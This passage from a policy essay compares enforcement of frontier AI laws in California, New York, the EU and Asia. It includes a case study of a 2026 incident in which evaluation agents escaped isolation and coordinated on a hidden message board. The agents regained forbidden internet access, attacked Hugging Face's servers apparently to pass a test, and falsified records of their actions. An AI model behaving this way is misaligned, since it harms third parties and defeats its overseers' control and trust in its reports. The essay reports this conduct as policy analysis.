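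A well-funded industry body could find out more about models than most regulators can, because it could hire the engineers and buy the computing power to test them properly. It would also have few members to watch. But INPO relies on engineers from one company to inspect another, and AI developers would not want a rival's staff reading their research, so the body would need its own inspectors. It would also lack a measure of safety as simple as the number of emergency shutdowns at a reactor.

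The sanction is the weakest part of the plan. Unless the law, an insurer or a large customer requires membership, a developer can resign when the rules become expensive. Meta might never join, and Cohere's complaint suggests it wouldn't want to either. Chinese developers would be outside in any case. Members would then pay to comply with strict rules while their competitors did not, which would give them an argument for relaxing the rules. Members could press outsiders to join by agreeing not to do business with them, but that agreement would invite an antitrust suit.

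It is less certain than it was a year ago whether a public authority could take over. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. This suggests that an industry body has little to fear from the White House. But Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and LaCasse noted that Gates has asked Congress to create a standalone AI regulator. States can already sue, and the European Commission can fine developers or restrict their models in Europe. DeMarzo and colleagues' model suggests that the Standards Authority will be stricter when these threats are stronger. A pledge could also weaken the threats if legislators come to think that the companies have dealt with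 the problem.

Congress could supply what the plan lacks without creating a large new regulator. It could require developers of the most capable models to join the Authority, and have a federal agency approve the Authority's rules, hear appeals and step in when it fails to enforce them. Reserving most of the Authority's board seats for people from outside the industry would partly answer Gomez's complaint. Congress need not make membership compulsory at first. From 1964 to 1983, American brokers could stay out of FINRA's predecessor if they accepted direct regulation by the SEC instead. A similar choice would let Cohere avoid a body run by its rivals, while every developer would still be regulated by either that body or the federal agency.

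## Regimes with the same goal compared

The effect of enforcement design is easiest to see by comparing regimes that share a goal, and laws on frontier AI increasingly share duties as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four measures that recur in American state bills and foreign laws, including having a safety framework, publishing it and assessing risks. If regimes share a goal and the main duties, the remaining differences are in who checks that developers comply and what happens to those that don't.

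Officials may apply a law very differently from how it reads. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal framework for assessing the risks of new models. The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies face no legally enforceable penalty for departing from it. Yet ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework by mid-October. As written, this is among the weakest regimes, but it may be the only American one that actually keeps models off the market.

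Comparisons between regimes can mislead for other reasons. Newer regimes started when models were more capable. Coverage overlaps, so when OpenAI reports an accident, it is hard to say whether California, the EU or fear of bad publicity prompted it. The regimes also govern the same few companies, so a law can change what developers do outside its jurisdiction. Suppose California's law led every developer to search the logs of all its models each week. A researcher who compared California with a state that had no such law would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the law had achieved nothing.

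There are too few developers and incidents to solve these problems statistically. But we can follow a single measure from draft to law, which keeps the jurisdiction and purpose the same, and take a single event and work out what each regime required.

### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 and its successor, SB 53, had the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and the same purpose of preventing catastrophes caused by frontier models. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have:

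- forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and to be able to shut the model down;
- required an outside audit every year from 2026;
- required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt;
- set maximum penalties as a share of the model's computing cost.

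SB 53 contains none of these. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, defines incidents more narrowly and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have brought back annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. SB 53 kept whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing facilities, and it requires developers to disclose more than SB 1047 would have.

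OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Wiener publicly credited Anthropic's suggestions, which is unusually direct evidence that a company changed a bill. The New Republic later described the signing of SB 53 as the end of a "years-long lobbying battle".

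Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anybody used them in a risky setting, and could give the public a false sense of security. This doesn't explain the differences between the two bills very well, because its successor, SB 53, also covers only very large models and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

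*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for Newsom after the veto, does not argue for or against any particular bill. It favours both transparency, which became the core of SB 53, and independent third-party assessment, which SB 53 doesn't require. The experts' advice can therefore explain why the disclosure duties were added, but not why the audit was dropped.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the evidence of deliberate industry action is strong, and policy clearly shifted towards the industry. The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is weaker, because Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and some academic researchers also opposed the bill. The hardest part to prove is that the public was worse off. SB 1047 might have driven research elsewhere or discouraged developers from looking for risks, and nobody can observe how it would have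 worked.

### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted at the time that the bill would bar the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Hochul negotiated changes in December 2025 before signing the bill, and in New York the legislature then passes such changes as a separate amendment. The amendments removed the bar on releases, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and postponed the law's start to January 2027. They also replaced a test based on computing spending with the $500 million revenue threshold.

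Hochul said she wanted to build on California's law, SB 53, and create a common benchmark for the two states. According to press reports, her first counter-proposal replaced most of the bill with SB 53's wording after technology companies lobbied against the bill. A month before Hochul signed the bill, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first electoral target.

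We can partly test Hochul's explanation against the final text. If the aim was to match California, the changes should have brought New York's law closer to SB 53, and most of them did. The exceptions all made the law stricter than California's: New York kept its 72-hour deadline, set a higher penalty for repeat violations and gained an oversight office. This pattern fits a governor who wanted to match California and legislators who bargained for more. It also fits successful lobbying, because companies that preferred SB 53 to the RAISE Act would have asked for the same changes.

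When states copy a law, they also spread any influence that companies had on the original. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a set that appears to be deliberately coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. A clause that companies weakened in California could therefore spread to the other two states without more lobbying. Harmonisation still helps developers, who have to learn only one set of definitions, and it helps the public if those definitions are good.

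### Europe's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act. The main change was to delay the duties for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The new start dates would depend on when technical standards were available, but would be no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both preferred to fix the start at those later dates.

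In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Siemens Energy and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission said it was proposing the delay because the harmonised standards were late, which was true. There is no public evidence that companies on the standards committee slowed the work on purpose.

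The Commission proposed a delay where it had a practical reason for one. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, and the Commission did not postpone their duties or the date its own enforcement would begin. If corporate pressure alone had driven the decision, the delay would probably have covered general-purpose models too.

| Change | Did companies seek it? | Evidence that they caused it |
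|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's amendments of August 2024 | Yes, Anthropic did | Strong |
| Veto of SB 1047 and lighter duties in SB 53 | Yes | Weak to moderate, since others also opposed SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act's amendments | Yes | Moderate, though matching California explains many of them |
| EU delay for high-risk uses | Yes | Weak, since the standards were late |
| EU delay for general-purpose models | Yes, but they didn't get it | Absent |

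### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its released products have. Agents, copies of a model that work on a task by themselves, escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find a way to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part.

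Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

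The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) noted that the investigators' account covers only 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope. The earlier warnings come from OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
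| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 8 July | After a security repair, agents rebuild their message board and regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security team detects unusual activity and investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
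| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role |

Staff who saw the June alert decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection.

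### What the American regimes required

SB 53 was in force, but California officials concluded that it did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so three of the law's four categories could not apply.

The remaining category is deception of the developer, and some agents did falsify records of their own actions. The test measured hacking ability rather than deception, so the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour might not apply. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the falsification showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the research model used enough computing power for the law to cover it is also unclear, though OpenAI says it was comparable in scale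 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The legal research group LawAI called the answer "far from clear", which fits the text better than a flat no.

Even a compulsory report would have contained little. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a "short and plain" description. The law doesn't let the state demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. OpenAI's voluntary account was far more detailed. The state also receives summaries of internal risk assessments, but these cover only what the company chose to assess.

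The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) also accepts confidential reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could have alerted the state before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. However, a victim may know what damage an attack did but often can't tell which company's model caused it.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so their laws, neither of which was in force, would have left the same doubt about whether the event qualified. New York's shorter deadline doesn't help if the event falls outside the definition.

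Neither of the two White House pledges required companies to report to a named authority by a fixed date. In the 2023 pledge, OpenAI and other companies promised to share information about risks. The September 2026 agreement, signed two months after the intrusion, would presumably have required OpenAI to fix its controls, but to a standard the company chose itself.

### What the EU required

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the intrusion. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by Maarten Herbosch, examines whether it had to. The analysis depends on three questions.

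The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits this case, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report. But the Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the code of practice that OpenAI signed. Neither document binds a court, though the Commission is the only enforcer and says it will follow its own interpretation.

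A breach seems to count even if the model is the attacker, because the guidelines give the example of a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment.

The Act mainly applies to models that a company has placed on the European market, and OpenAI never released the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a stronger basis for a report because it went on sale two days before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. A company must report an incident even if its model contributed only indirectly, and a useful report would also have had to describe the research model. If the research model had acted alone, the duty to report might not have applied.

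On the Commission's reading, OpenAI probably had to report. The code allows five days to report a serious security breach, so the deadline was 25 July if OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August, so it would have had trouble punishing a failure to report that ended before then.

The table assumes that OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July and that each law applied. It shows when a report would have been due and the maximum financial penalty for a first failure to file one.

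| Regime | In force in July 2026? | Was a report required? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, according to officials; arguable from the text | Emergency services office by 4 August | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Same doubt as in California | State by 23 July | $1 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | Same doubt as in California | Not applicable | $1 million |
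| EU AI Act and code | Duties yes, fines from August 2026 | Probably | AI Office by 25 July | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House pledges, 2023 | Yes, voluntary | No fixed duty | None | None |
| White House agreement, 2026 | No, signed in September | No | None | None |

OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. It deserves credit for that, but the early disclosure doesn't show that the EU's law worked. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion and was investigating it, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI under any regime.

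Another incident is a better test because it involved the same company and the same law. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI may have read the definition literally and honestly concluded that it had no duty to report, and the incident may also have been less serious. Still, the possibility of a very large fine doesn't produce reports if the company can reasonably decide that the rule doesn't apply.

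The EU's greater powers made a difference after the disclosures. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had demanded more information from both companies about their summer incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. They became public in October, little more than two months after the Commission's powers began. Legal experts dispute how far the Act reaches, so the companies may contest the requests. In California, the Attorney General sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. SB 53's penalties contributed little to what the intrusion cost the company.

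### What the abandoned drafts would have required

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed both defined an incident to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The intrusion fits their definitions much better than SB 53's, although OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

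The drafts might also have required a report before the attack. Both gave the developer 72 hours to report after it learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the alert of 27 June met that test, a report would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Even if SB 53 had used the broader definition, its 15-day limit would have made the report due on 12 July, a day after the attack.

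An early report would have given a state official a reason to ask why agents without internet access had found a way to get it. The report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's staff saw the alert and let the evaluation continue, and an official with less information might have done the same. But California's narrower definition removed the opportunity to ask, and New York copied that definition. This is the clearest evidence that the changes from draft to law moved the regimes away from their stated objective, whoever was responsible for them.

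California is now reconsidering the definition. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments that would cover losses of control like this one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI supports a stricter law. OpenAI may have learned from the intrusion, or it may want its competitors to face the same duties now that it is under scrutiny. If the amendments are good, California can accept OpenAI's support whatever the motive.

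### Laws with small penalties or none

South Korea and Japan have gone further than the American states in limiting penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to prepare for safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting its safety duties only after the developer ignores an order to correct the problem. This process resembles the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid, but the law has no higher level severe enough to trouble a large developer.

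Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. Other laws, such as those on privacy and hacking, still apply.

The title and main provisions of Japan's law concern promoting AI. Its stated objective therefore differs from that of the EU's law, and it would be unfair to call it a failed version of the same thing. South Korea's law also has promotion as an aim, alongside trust and safety. Light enforcement is a shortfall only to the extent that a law is meant to provide protection, and Japan's is meant to provide less than the EU's.

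### Whether transparency is the right place to start

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets. Bailey argues that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A transparency law still holds developers to safety commitments.

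The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others also values disclosure as evidence for later laws, and the aftermath of the intrusion partly supports this view. Within months of OpenAI's disclosures, California had begun to revise its definition, the AI Office had asked questions and OpenAI itself wanted a stricter law. Politicians did not need to predict in 2025 that agents would organise themselves on a message board. But SB 53 did not require these disclosures. OpenAI made them after Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, and a company with a less visible accident might not have disclosed it. The episode is therefore good evidence that transparency is valuable, but much weaker evidence for the transparency laws that states have passed.

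Critics reply that disclosure changes little unless it has consequences. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that SB 53 basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest. Under SB 53, a developer could honestly publish a plan that accepts far too much risk, and the state would have no legal ground to object.

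The effect of disclosure can be uncertain even in a simple case, such as restaurant hygiene. In 1998 Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display a grade from official inspections. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that this reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 per cent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found no good evidence of that effect, because a salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the grades were introduced. Diners could at least see an inspector's grade and choose another restaurant. With AI, the public has only the developer's own description of the risks, and people who might be hurt by a model they don't use can't protect themselves by switching to another.

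Bailey's argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, but a law can impose consequences without them. LawAI's proposed amendments would require developers to report when a model gets around their controls, whether or not harm results. They would also let Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. A developer could still choose its own tests and safeguards, but it could no longer decide alone how much the state learns when they fail.
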